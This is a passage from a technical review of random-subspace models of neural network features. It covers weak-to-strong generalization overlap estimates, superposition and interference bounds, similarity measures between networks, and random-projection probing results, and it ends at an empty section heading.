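Dong and colleagues ran simulations with d = 20,000, d_s = 100 and d_w = 200. At these dimensions, the chance overlap is 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. They tested overlaps of 10, 50 and 90 by making the subspaces share that many coordinates exactly. The table shows the results of their formula for these three overlaps and for the chance overlap.

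| Overlap c | Variance kept, N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chance) | 10.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 32.5% | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45.0% |

Even the smallest tested overlap is ten times the chance value, so the random-subspace model would predict a much larger reduction in noise than any simulated pair could achieve. The simulations matched the theory. With an overlap of 10, a moderate n and a large N, the strong model outperformed both its teacher and a copy of itself trained directly on the n noisy labels, but with an overlap of 90 it outperformed only the teacher.

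Two independent random subspaces would also be nearly useless for the task, because in this setting they would capture 0.5 and 1 percent of the squared length of a fixed target direction. A more consistent assumption is that both subspaces contain the target and are otherwise random. The overlap then averages 1 + 99 × 199/19,999, or about 2. If a task needs r directions and both subspaces contain all of them, the overlap is at least r, so two models that fully represent a complex task cannot have a very small overlap.

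The simulated task depends on 300 coordinates, with weights that favour the earlier ones. At an overlap of 10, the strong model has the first 100 coordinates and the weak model has coordinates 91 to 290. If the task's coefficients are uniformly random over all 20,000 coordinates, as the description suggests, the weak model misses about 80 percent of the signal's variance. Dong and colleagues require the missing signal to be small only relative to the label noise. Here the whole signal has a variance of about 0.0003, and the noise has a variance of 0.01. When they reduced the noise variance to 0.0004, the strong model sometimes failed to outperform the weak model that taught it.

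The theory of Xue and colleagues centers on the parts of the task that the strong model's features can represent but the weak model's cannot. They find that the strong model falls short on these parts. The harmful directions are therefore those that only the strong model has, whereas the helpful directions in Dong and colleagues' formula are those that only the weak model has. Independent random subspaces barely overlap, so they would make both effects as large as possible.

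Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the strong model's features change during training. They assume that pretraining has found a k-dimensional subspace containing the target direction but has not identified the direction itself. A subspace drawn independently of the target would not satisfy this assumption. The relevant neurons start in random directions that lie almost entirely within the pretrained subspace. The number of training steps needed grows like k^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on d.

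### Matching models of different widths

Two real models often have layers of different widths, so their feature subspaces do not lie in a common space. Dong and colleagues map the narrower space into the wider one with a random unitary matrix Γ, which preserves lengths and angles. If the columns of V_s and V_w are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two feature subspaces, Dong and colleagues estimate the correlation dimension as the sum of the squared entries of V_sᵀΓV_w.

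The average of this estimate does not depend on what the models have learned. Let D be the larger of the two models' widths. If the strong model is wider, the matrix Γ sends the weak model's subspace to a uniformly random d_w-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional space, independent of the strong model's subspace. If the weak model is wider, the transpose of Γ does the same to the strong model's subspace. In both cases, the average overlap is d_s d_w/D.

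Dong and colleagues justify the estimate by arguing that Γ preserves the essential information in each subspace. Γ preserves the geometry within each subspace, but it randomises the angles between them, and the correlation dimension measures those angles. The estimate would therefore give the chance value even for a model compared with an exact copy of itself. By their count, the image network ResNet50 uses 522 of its 2,048 dimensions, so its true overlap with a copy is 522, but the estimate would average 133.

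The next table compares their estimates with two calculations. The first five rows are for guessing ages from photographs of faces, with the image model CLIP-B32 as the strong model (width 768, d_s = 443). The last four are for recognising coloured digits, with DINOv2-S14 as the strong model (width 384, d_s = 28). They count the dimensions needed to keep 99 percent of the variance.

| Weak model | Width | d_w | d_s d_w / larger width | d_s d_w / smaller width | Reported estimate |
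|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 111.9 | 167.9 | 167.64 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 86.5 | 129.8 | 129.97 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 112.9 | 301.1 | 301.06 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 133.0 | 354.7 | 354.52 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 127.4 | 339.7 | 339.90 |
| ResNet-18-D | 512 | 117 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 6.23 |
| ResNet-34-D | 512 | 127 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 7.07 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 121 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.74 |
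| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 128 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 1.88 |

The dimensions and widths alone account almost completely for the estimates in both experiments. The digit estimates are within 8 percent of the predicted average, which is d_s d_w divided by the larger width. The face estimates are within 0.2 percent of d_s d_w divided by the smaller width. For any random matrix with independent orientation, the average is d_s d_w times the mean squared entry, and a unitary matrix has a mean squared entry of 1 divided by the larger width. The mean squared entry would be 1 divided by the smaller width, matching the face estimates, if Dong and colleagues had scaled the matrix up so that it preserved average length when mapping from the wider space to the narrower one.

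These estimates measure only how many dimensions each model uses on each dataset, so they cannot show whether the weak and strong models share features. Dong and colleagues conclude from them that the subspaces "are not aligned in practice", but perfectly aligned subspaces would have produced the same numbers.

This also affects Dong and colleagues' finding that strong models gained more from teachers with a lower ratio of c to d_w. In the face experiment, the estimated ratio is about 0.87 for every teacher of width 512 and 0.58 for every teacher of width 2,048, so it only separates narrow ResNets from wide ones. The wide ones are also deeper and use more dimensions than the strong model, and the theory predicts that using more dimensions helps in itself. For the digit experiment, they chose teachers with similar numbers of dimensions, but the ratio again only separates the two widths. When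 they added noise to the labels, the strong models' relative gains increased, as the variance formula predicts. This evidence that noise reduction matters doesn't rely on the estimate.

In a third experiment, on the sentiment of film reviews, they fine-tuned whole language models and treated the gradient with respect to each parameter as a feature. They kept the same number of parameters from each model, equal to 1 percent of the smaller model's total. The four estimates, from 8.5 to 81, are within about 35 percent of the chance value, d_s d_w divided by the number of parameters kept. This is again unsurprising, because a given position in one model's list of parameters has no particular relation to the same position in the other's.

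### Using the inputs as common coordinates

Two networks that process the same inputs can be compared without matching their units. As in Johnstone's analysis of canonical correlations, k features measured on n inputs span a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space with one coordinate per input. Rotating a network's activations does not change this subspace, and the two networks can have different widths.

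In Dong and colleagues' Gaussian model, the correlation dimension c can be estimated by whitening each set of features, computing the covariance of every strong feature with every weak feature, and adding up the squares. With enough inputs, the sum approaches c. For unrelated features, it averages d_s d_w/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, a result that Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). This is the km/d law with n − 1 in place of the ambient dimension, where the one is subtracted because of centring. For CLIP-B32 and ResNet50 on the 23,708 face images, the sum expected by chance would be about 10 out of a possible 443, so shared features could raise it well above chance.

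Xue and colleagues also use shared inputs. They represent each model by its kernel, the table of inner products between its representations of every pair of inputs. This table has the same size for every model. They use the kernels to calculate how much the strong model can learn that the weak model cannot. This measure uses no labels from the task, but it correlated strongly with the strong models' performance in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models.

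Measures based on inputs depend on the variances of the activations as well as on the angles between the subspaces. Park and colleagues projected a language model's activations onto a subspace found by a probe and onto a random one, then compared the results using linear CKA, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that gives high-variance directions more weight. Two random subspaces of this size are almost perpendicular, yet the average score for a random subspace reached about 0.2. When a few directions dominate the variance, even nearly perpendicular subspaces can capture some of the same variation.

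### Overlaps between trained networks

*Exploring the common principal subspace of deep features in neural networks* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) made an early claim of large overlap. They arranged each network's features in a matrix with one row per image and took its top left singular vector, which has one entry per image. On CIFAR-10, these vectors had cosines close to 1 for eight combinations of architecture and training method, including networks trained without labels. Two random vectors with an entry for each of the 50,000 training images would have a typical cosine of 0.004. Early in training, a network's vector was typically 70 to 80 degrees from its final position.

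This is evidence for one shared direction rather than a larger subspace. *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the second to sixth singular vectors did not show the same agreement.

Even the shared direction may partly reflect the average activation. The description of the method does not mention centring the features, and many image networks apply a ReLU before the layer studied, so their features are never negative. Without centring, the top singular vector of such features has no negative entries either. Two unrelated vectors with positive entries that vary by 20 percent around their mean have a cosine of 0.96. Liu and colleagues checked that the entries were not all identical, but that does not rule out this explanation. The average activation does not readily explain the large angles early in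 training, though, so some of the agreement may be learned.

Shuffling the inputs of one network would reveal the problem, because a cosine that comes only from positive entries would remain after the shuffle. Gröger and colleagues use this test to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow more capable, even when some process images and others text. The original evidence used 1,024 pairs of images and texts, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in many of the networks. If two centred representations each fill all 1,023 available dimensions, their unweighted overlap is as large as it can be, even when they are unrelated. Weighted scores such as CKA are less affected, but their chance value still grows with width. Searching every pair of layers for the best match raises the scores further, especially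 for deep networks.

Gröger and colleagues recomputed each score on shuffled data, repeating the search over layers, and counted only the amount by which the original score exceeded the usual shuffled score. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For measures of whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours, the correlations hardly changed, staying near 0.85. With ten neighbours, chance agreement is about 1 percent at any width. More capable networks therefore seem increasingly to place the same inputs close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall geometry converges. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows in simulations that similarity scores can also change with how tightly networks pack their features, even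 when the features are the same.

Model outputs are another set of common coordinates. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) measures how two language models' outputs respond to 36 adjustable gates on newly added blocks, which gives each model a 36-dimensional subspace of a space with nearly 13 million dimensions. About 15 of the 36 principal angles between the subspaces were below 85 degrees, five were below 80 and one was below 60. These angles imply an overlap of at least about 0.4, which is thousands of times the chance value of 0.0001 but only slightly more than 1 percent of the maximum. Part of the excess over chance may arise because language models' outputs tend to vary much more along some directions than others, which a uniformly random baseline does not account for.

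*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the same activation space. Each autoencoder describes an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of these directions rarely reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. But the leading subspace they span in one run also accounts for much of the variation among the corresponding directions in other runs, whereas an independent random subspace of dimension r would account for only r/d on average. The data therefore largely determines the subspace, even though the individual directions can look arbitrary from run to run.

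## Random directions as a model of many stored features

A layer may carry more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition and suggests that networks achieve it by giving features almost perpendicular directions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, so with more than d features, some must overlap. A probe that reads one feature then also picks up unwanted signal from the features that overlap with it, called interference.

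Theorists usually model a layer that stores many features by drawing a direction for each of the m features, independently and uniformly at random. The directions of the features active in any one input span a random subspace, so this extends the random-subspace model from one subspace to many.

Random directions work well because nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in absolute value, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). Since m directions form fewer than m²/2 pairs, a set with every cosine below μ in absolute value exists whenever m is less than exp(dμ²/4). For d = 4096, that allows about 28,000 directions with cosines below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with cosines below 0.2.

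When m features share d dimensions and m is much larger than d, choosing their directions carefully could reduce overlap only slightly compared with choosing them at random. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give m(m − d)/d as the minimum sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct features. For random directions, the sum averages m(m − 1)/d. This average is about 4 percent above the minimum for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, but almost twice the minimum for 60 features in 30 dimensions.

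### How interference adds up

Suppose feature j has the value z_j and a direction a_j of length one, and the activation vector is the sum of all the z_j a_j. A probe that takes the inner product with a_i reads

z_i + Σ z_j (a_i · a_j), summed over all j other than i.

The interference on feature i is the sum of the other features' values, each multiplied by the cosine between its direction and a_i. Each cosine a_i · a_j has mean zero and variance 1/d, and for a given a_i the cosines are independent of one another. The variance of the interference is therefore the sum of the other features' squared values, divided by d. If s features are active with value 1, the variance is s/d for an inactive feature and (s − 1)/d for an active one.

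With d = 4096 and s = 41, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both 0 ("absent") and 1 ("present"). If the layer stores 100,000 features, at least one inactive feature crosses the threshold on about 3 percent of inputs. With 400 active features instead of 41, the standard deviation rises to 0.31 and about 5,500 inactive features cross the threshold on every input.

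The same layer scores poorly under linear regression. If all features are equally common, each is active in about one input in 2,400, so its variance is only 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the interference. A linear regression on the reading therefore explains only about 4 percent of the feature's variance, even though the threshold identifies the feature almost perfectly. Other linear probes can hardly do better, since Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features of equal variance, linear readouts explain at most d/m of the variance on average, which is also about 4 percent here. A low regression score is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a rare feature.

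### How many features fit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng ask how many dimensions a layer needs for one fixed linear probe per feature to read that feature's value with an error below ε whenever at most s features are active. Feature values range from −1 to 1. They prove that on the order of s² log m dimensions are enough for m features. In the proof, they draw feature directions at random and keep the cosine between any two smaller than ε/s in absolute value, so the errors from s active features add up to less than ε. By the counting argument above, this takes about 4s² ln(m)/ε² dimensions. For 100,000 features, 4,096 dimensions and an error of 0.5, the proof allows up to four active features.

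They also prove that no other arrangement needs far fewer dimensions, even if the network writes each feature along one direction and the probe reads it along another. The table of inner products between every reading vector and every writing vector has rank at most d. Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/s. By a result from graph theory, some feature then has at least 2s such partners. At least s of these interfere with the same sign, and activating them together pushes the error above ε. The required dimension is therefore at least of order (s²/log s) log(m/s), provided m is large enough compared with s. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function such as ReLU to the probe does not change this order.

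Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, obtains a much smaller requirement by asking for less. He fixes the set of active features before drawing the directions, and allows a small probability δ of failure. The directions are uniformly random, and the feature values are at most 1 in size and independent of the directions. He shows that the interference on one feature exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2s)). Adding this up over all m features gives a sufficient dimension of

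d = (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

which is of order s log m. In the example, this allows 30 active features with a failure probability of 1 percent. Noise in the activations uses up part of the permitted error, and the amount of noise the guarantee can tolerate shrinks like 1/√(log m).

A nonlinear decoder can work with even fewer dimensions. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about s log(m/s) dimensions are enough if the decoder searches for the sparsest combination of features that produces the activation vector.

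| How features are read | Sufficient dimension | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear probes | Order s² log m | Every input with at most s active features |
| Fixed linear probes | Order s log m | An active set chosen independently of the directions, with high probability |
| Nonlinear sparse recovery | Order s log(m/s) | Every input with at most s active features |

### Why the two linear bounds differ

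Both bounds for linear probes use the same random directions, but the interference adds up differently in each. For an active set chosen without regard to the directions, the cosines have random signs and mostly cancel, so the total grows like √s. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total grows like s. Solving for d squares these rates, so the bound grows like s in the first case and s² in the worst case.

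In the example, 41 features chosen at random typically produce interference of about 0.1. Someone who knew the directions could instead pick the 41 features whose directions lie closest to that of a given inactive feature. Their cosines with it average 0.056, so together they add about 2.3 to its reading, more than twice the reading of an active feature.

Vompa's bound describes typical inputs better than the worst-case bound does, as long as features that tend to occur together do not have related directions. With δ = 0.01, it still allows up to 10,000 of a million inputs, on average, to contain at least one error above the tolerance. The worst-case bound matters when someone searches for inputs that cause errors. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

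Vompa checked the calculation in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 stored features and 512 dimensions. The observed failure rate approached a Gaussian estimate as failures became rare. The simulations also chose both the directions and the active features at random, so they test the mathematics but not how well it fits trained networks. Vompa writes that it is unknown to what extent language models use this kind of storage.

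### What an existence proof leaves open

The lower bound applies to any network that stores features linearly and reads them with fixed linear probes, whatever directions it uses. The upper bounds only show that good arrangements exist. Drawing directions at random is a convenient way to find one, but training might produce a different one.

An arrangement can be good without looking random. Garg and colleagues construct one in which all the writing directions nearly coincide. A simplified version starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_i and adds two new axes, u and v, perpendicular to all of them and to each other. The network writes feature i along c_i + 3u, and the probe reads it along c_i + 3v. Because u and v are perpendicular, adding them doesn't change the inner product of one feature's reading vector with another's writing vector, so the interference stays the same. But any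 two writing directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and a feature's own reading and writing directions have a cosine of only 0.1. Someone who measured the angles between writing directions would wrongly conclude that the features were hard to tell apart.

Each direction can look random relative to the units even if the directions are not independent of one another. Applying the same random rotation to all of them makes each one look random, but leaves the cosines between them and their interference unchanged.

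### Regular shapes in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features that were independent, equally important and equally sparse, which should suit the random model. Each network compressed 400 features into 30 dimensions with a matrix W, then reconstructed them by multiplying by the transpose of W, adding a constant to each result and applying ReLU.

"Toy Models of Superposition" measures how features share the space by dividing each feature's squared length by the sum of the squared inner products between that feature's unit vector and every feature's vector, including its own. The result is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 1/2 for each member of a pair pointing in opposite directions. As the sparsity varied, the values clustered at particular fractions. Besides opposite pairs, the networks formed tetrahedra (3/4), triangles (2/3), pentagons (2/5) and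 square antiprisms (3/8), often in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Sixty random directions in 30 dimensions would each have a value of about 1/3, whereas 30 mutually perpendicular opposite pairs would give every feature a value of 1/2.

Opposite pairs work because ReLU removes negative interference. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one dimension stores two independent yes-or-no features along +1 and −1. ReLU recovers both values exactly if only one feature is active, so errors occur only when both are active and cancel out. If each is active 1 percent of the time, the ReLU decoder explains 99 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50 percent. Regular arrangements of directions can also make some inputs indistinguishable. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane sum to zero, so no decoder can tell an input with all three features equally active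 from one with none.

These results show that training can produce an orderly arrangement even when the features are interchangeable in the data. It is uncertain how far this applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues say the shapes seem "too elegant to be true" and suspect that they are partly specific to the toy model. Shi and colleagues report that replacing ReLU with a different activation function produced one large block of overlapping features instead of small shapes. The toy networks also stored fewer than three features per dimension in these shapes. With many more features per dimension, random directions are already close to the minimum total overlap, so an orderly arrangement would reduce that total by less.

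### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. This dependence does not change the average squared interference if the directions are random and unrelated to how features co-occur, because the signs of the cosines still cancel on average. The dependence matters once training arranges directions according to which features appear together.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this using text from Wikipedia. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1,621,198 training examples and 180,133 validation examples. They trained the same kind of ReLU network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress and reconstruct the list of words present in each block. Each word is a known feature,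 so they could measure its direction and reconstruction directly.

The networks placed related words close together, especially when the compressed layer was small or when training penalised large weights. The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they co-occurred in the text. A linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance of the month words. If a 1,000-dimensional layer stored 10,000 independent and equally common words, a linear decoder could explain at most 10 percent of their variance on average. The correlations between the months clearly help the decoder, though some of the difference may come from the months being common words.

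Interference can help when features, such as words, tend to occur together, because the presence of one is then evidence for the other. Suppose two features always have equal values, and a layer writes both along one axis, each with length 0.71. The reading for either is half its own value plus half the other's, which equals the correct value. Under the random model's definition, the half from the other feature is interference. Sharing an axis takes one dimension and a total squared weight of 1, compared with two dimensions and a squared weight of 2 for separate storage, so a penalty on weights favours sharing.

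The word "Beatles" shows the effect in the trained networks. When it was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real text, the network explained more than half of its variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation examples that contained it. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. Words with less than 30 percent of their variance explained still formed clusters by topic, so closeness in direction did not guarantee a good reconstruction.

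The same arrangement makes errors larger when words appear in unfamiliar combinations. If ten active features each have a cosine of 0.2 with an inactive one, they add 2.0 to its reading, twenty times the typical interference in the earlier random example. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, a negative constant and ReLU suppressed such false positives but also weakened the reading of a word outside its usual context. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as a combination that a network must recover without help from familiar associations.

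Correlations can also make interference smaller than the random model predicts. Features that never occur together can point in opposite directions along the same line without interfering. For instance, a network could store "this text is in French" and "this text is in Japanese" this way if no text is in both languages. If two features stored this way always occurred together, they would cancel each time and the network would lose both. The random model gives a fair estimate of interference only when training has not moved features that occur together further apart or closer together.

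Structure can also arise without any correlation in the inputs, because the task can determine which subspace matters. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two US cities lies further north, south, east or west, with each pair of cities appearing only once. A linear probe explained 98 percent of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on. Keeping only the directions that carried the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing those directions reduced it to 22 percent.

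Prieto and colleagues' main networks had one compressed layer and used the same matrix to write and read features, so they were much simpler than a language model. Clusters and an ordered circle of months also appeared in a two-layer transformer, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of the main design. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when helpful interference outweighs the harmful kind.

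### Networks that store the same features differently

Random directions also affect comparisons between networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* considers two networks that store the same features using independent d × m Gaussian matrices, with one column per feature. The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The rows of each matrix span a uniformly random d-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional feature space. By the overlap formula, two such subspaces have an average overlap of d²/m, out of a maximum of d. A linear regression from one network's activations to the other's therefore explains d/m of the variance on average. Linear CKA and representational similarity analysis, which compares the two networks' similarities between pairs of inputs, both give about d/(d + m). For 100 units and 1,000 features, all three scores are around 0.1, although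 the networks store the same features.

The formulas matched simulations with 1,000 features, of which 2 to 64 were active, averaged over 200 pairs of matrices. In further simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but used fewer units. Recovering the features with sparse autoencoders before the comparison restored most of the lost similarity, provided the layer had enough units for sparse recovery.

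The evidence from real networks is weaker. The study compared layers of two image models, DINO and CLIP, using 50,000 photographs. For most pairs of layers, features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the other model's activations better than the raw activations did. But each autoencoder was trained partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, and its encoder is nonlinear, so it could outperform a linear regression even without superposition.

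The assumption that the matrices are independent is also extreme. Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that two networks trained on similar text might arrange related features in similar ways, and if they do, their scores should be higher than d/m. Unequal variances can also raise the scores, as they did for Park and colleagues' random subspaces.

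## Measurements in trained networks that match the random prediction

Measurements in trained networks sometimes match the values expected for a uniformly random subspace. The closest match comes from Bell's work on the geometry of stored activations and whether they reveal the text that produced them.

### Distances between texts

Bell measured ten language models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters, each at its middle layer. For many texts, Bell computed the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its activations, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the prediction error fastest. Bell kept the 128 directions that best account for all these gradients and span the "gradient subspace". Bell then compared the distance between representations of nearby texts in the full space with the distance that remains after projection onto the gradient subspace.

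A uniformly random subspace would keep about √(k/d) of the distance. With k = 128, that is 0.41 for GPT-2 Small (d = 768) and 0.16 for the two widest models (d = 5,120). A line fitted to the measured fractions against these predictions has a slope of 0.93, an intercept of 0.03 and an R² of 0.93. Because k is the same for every model, the fit tests only how the fraction falls as layers get wider. Some models deviated from the prediction by more than the fit suggests. OLMoE kept 0.283 of the distance instead of the predicted 0.250, and Phi-2 kept 0.257 instead of 0.224, so both kept about 30 percent more squared distance than predicted.

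For GPT-2 Small, Bell also drew random subspaces. The table gives the percentage of the distance that each subspace keeps. The last two columns are for the complement, meaning all directions perpendicular to the gradient subspace. The complement has 768 − k dimensions, so its prediction is √(1 − k/d).

| k | Predicted | Random subspaces | Gradient subspace | Complement | Predicted for complement |
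|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| 64 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 96.5 | 95.7 |
| 128 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 39.4 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| 256 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 83.7 | 81.6 |

By the k/d law, the random subspaces would come close to the prediction in any network, so only the gradient subspace gives information about GPT-2. It falls 1.4 to 2.7 points short of the prediction. The complement exceeds the baseline for its own number of dimensions by at most about two points. Bell concludes that the complement is specially aligned with the directions that separate texts, because it far exceeds the baseline for k dimensions, but that baseline is too low for the complement, which has many more than k dimensions.

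The gradient subspace keeps about the same share of the distance between texts as a random subspace, but it preserves more of the network's predictions. Bell replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with their projection onto a 256-dimensional subspace and ran the later layers on the result. The model's top prediction stayed the same for 31 percent of texts with the gradient subspace and 1 percent with a random subspace.

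### Why the theorem does not explain the fit

If texts differed equally in every direction, any fixed k-dimensional subspace would capture k/d of the squared distance between them. Bell proves a version that allows some variation across directions. Let S be the average of δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between two representations, scaled to length one. If ε is the largest amount by which any eigenvalue of dS differs from 1, then every k-dimensional subspace captures an average share between (1 − ε)k/d and (1 + ε)k/d.

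The theorem is useful only if ε is small, but Bell measured values from 29 to 226. For GPT-2 Small, the theorem gives an upper bound of 5 on the average share, although no share can exceed 1. Bell therefore treats the √(k/d) law as an empirical regularity rather than a consequence of the theorem.

The same measurements show that a subspace could easily have exceeded the random prediction. In DeepSeek-R1-14B, ε is 226, so a single direction carries 227/5,120, or about 4.4 percent, of the squared differences between texts. A random 128-dimensional subspace captures only 2.5 percent, so any 128-dimensional subspace containing that direction would exceed the prediction.

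Bell also cites a comparison of genres as a sign that the differences are nearly isotropic. The principal angles between the 128 leading directions of difference among encyclopedia texts and the 128 among code samples ranged from 4.9 to 89.8 degrees. But the smallest angle between two random 128-dimensional subspaces would be about 42 degrees in a 768-dimensional layer, and larger in wider layers. At 4.9 degrees, the two genres share at least one leading direction almost exactly.

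### Could estimation noise produce the match?

For the three largest models, Bell estimated the gradient subspace from only 200 texts, in layers with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions. To check whether the estimate was stable, Bell repeated it on two separate sets of 200 texts for each model. The leading 128 directions from one set accounted for more than 99 percent of the squared gradients in that set, but only 5 to 7 percent in the other. 128 random directions would account for 2.5 to 3.1 percent.

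Noise of this kind could produce the √(k/d) law by itself. If the gradients were isotropic Gaussian noise, their leading directions would span a uniformly random subspace, by the same symmetry argument that applies to a Gaussian matrix, and that subspace would be independent of how texts differ. The real gradients share some structure, since each estimate does about twice as well as chance on new texts, but most of each estimated subspace is specific to the sample.

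A shared direction must be strong to be detectable in such a small sample. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the threshold from random matrix theory for one strong direction in isotropic noise. With d dimensions and n samples, the direction stands out in the sample covariance only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/n) times that of the noise. For 4,096 dimensions and 200 texts, this factor is 5.5. Even a direction with ten times the noise variance would be hard to locate, because the estimated direction would have a squared cosine of only about 0.23 with the true one. For Phi-2, with 2,560 dimensions and 2,000 texts, the factor is 2.1.

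Bell's other figures fit this explanation. The three models with 200 texts all have a ratio to the random baseline of about 1.00, while four of the six models with 2,000 texts exceed the baseline by 11 to 20 percent. Noise in the estimates may therefore be hiding a real alignment in the largest models, although the models also differ in architecture and training.

Noise may also explain why removing the gradient subspace from Mistral-7B barely changed its predictions, while keeping only that subspace ruined them. A random 128-dimensional subspace holds only about 3 percent of a vector's squared length in this layer, so removing one might be just as harmless. Bell instead takes the result as evidence that the model computes its predictions from the complement of the gradient subspace.

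GPT-2 Small is better evidence for the law. The measurement used 2,000 texts for 768 dimensions, and the gradient subspace preserves predictions far better than a random one, so the subspace is not just noise. The agreement with √(k/d) suggests that the directions to which the loss is most sensitive are mostly unrelated to the directions in which nearby texts differ.

### Accuracy after random projection

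Probes often work almost as well after a random projection, which also seems to favour the random model. In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) fine-tuned three networks on classification tasks and froze them. They then multiplied the final representations by a Gaussian matrix and trained a linear classifier on the result. For comparison, they projected onto the directions of highest variance, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and onto directions trained together with the classifier. The table gives accuracies in percent for the smallest projections.

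| Network and task | Dimensions | Full | Gaussian | PCA | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 kinds of small photograph | 2,048 → 128 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| ViT-B/16, 100 kinds of larger photograph | 768 → 64 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| BERT, whether one sentence implies another | 768 → 64 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

The losses are small, but ResNet-50 loses 2.2 points, about twice the 1 percent loss reported in the abstract for compression by up to a factor of 16. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little. They also tested only the last layer of networks already trained for the same task, where classes should be easiest to separate.

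Sixty-four random dimensions can be enough, even though they capture on average only 8 percent of the squared length of a target direction, because the activations may vary along only a few directions. If the activations fill an r-dimensional subspace, a random projection to r or more dimensions loses no linear information about them. Suppose every activation vector in the film review layer were a multiple of (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting onto one random direction would give that multiple scaled by a constant, and a probe could recover the positivity score exactly by undoing the scaling, even though the random direction captures on average only a third of the squared length of w.

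BERT's task had three classes, so the class averages span at most two dimensions after centring. The vision transformer had 100 classes and only 64 projected dimensions, so the class averages could not all be recovered exactly, yet accuracy fell by less than a point. Classification requires only enough separation, or margin, between the classes. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (2012) shows that projection preserves a margin well when it preserves the angle well. Tight clusters with wide gaps can therefore stay separable under considerable distortion.

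These experiments cannot show that the relevant subspace is uniformly random. Because a Gaussian matrix is rotation invariant, the distribution of accuracies would be the same whether the relevant subspace lay along a few units or were oriented randomly.

High accuracy is evidence against isotropic activations combined with an unrelated target. In an isotropic 768-dimensional layer, a random 64-dimensional projection would let a linear probe explain only 8 percent of the variance of a linear target. Accuracy probably stays high after projection because the classes differ along strong directions, which is also why random concepts did well on bird species. The information is redundant in that many different subspaces contain enough of it.

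The number of random dimensions needed depends on what the probe predicts. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) used image networks' features to predict recordings from the visual cortex. Projecting the features to 30,000 random dimensions barely changed the fits in four networks. For one of them, DeiT-S, the fit improved quickly over the first dimensions added but matched that of the full features only at about 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions.

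### Weights that look random

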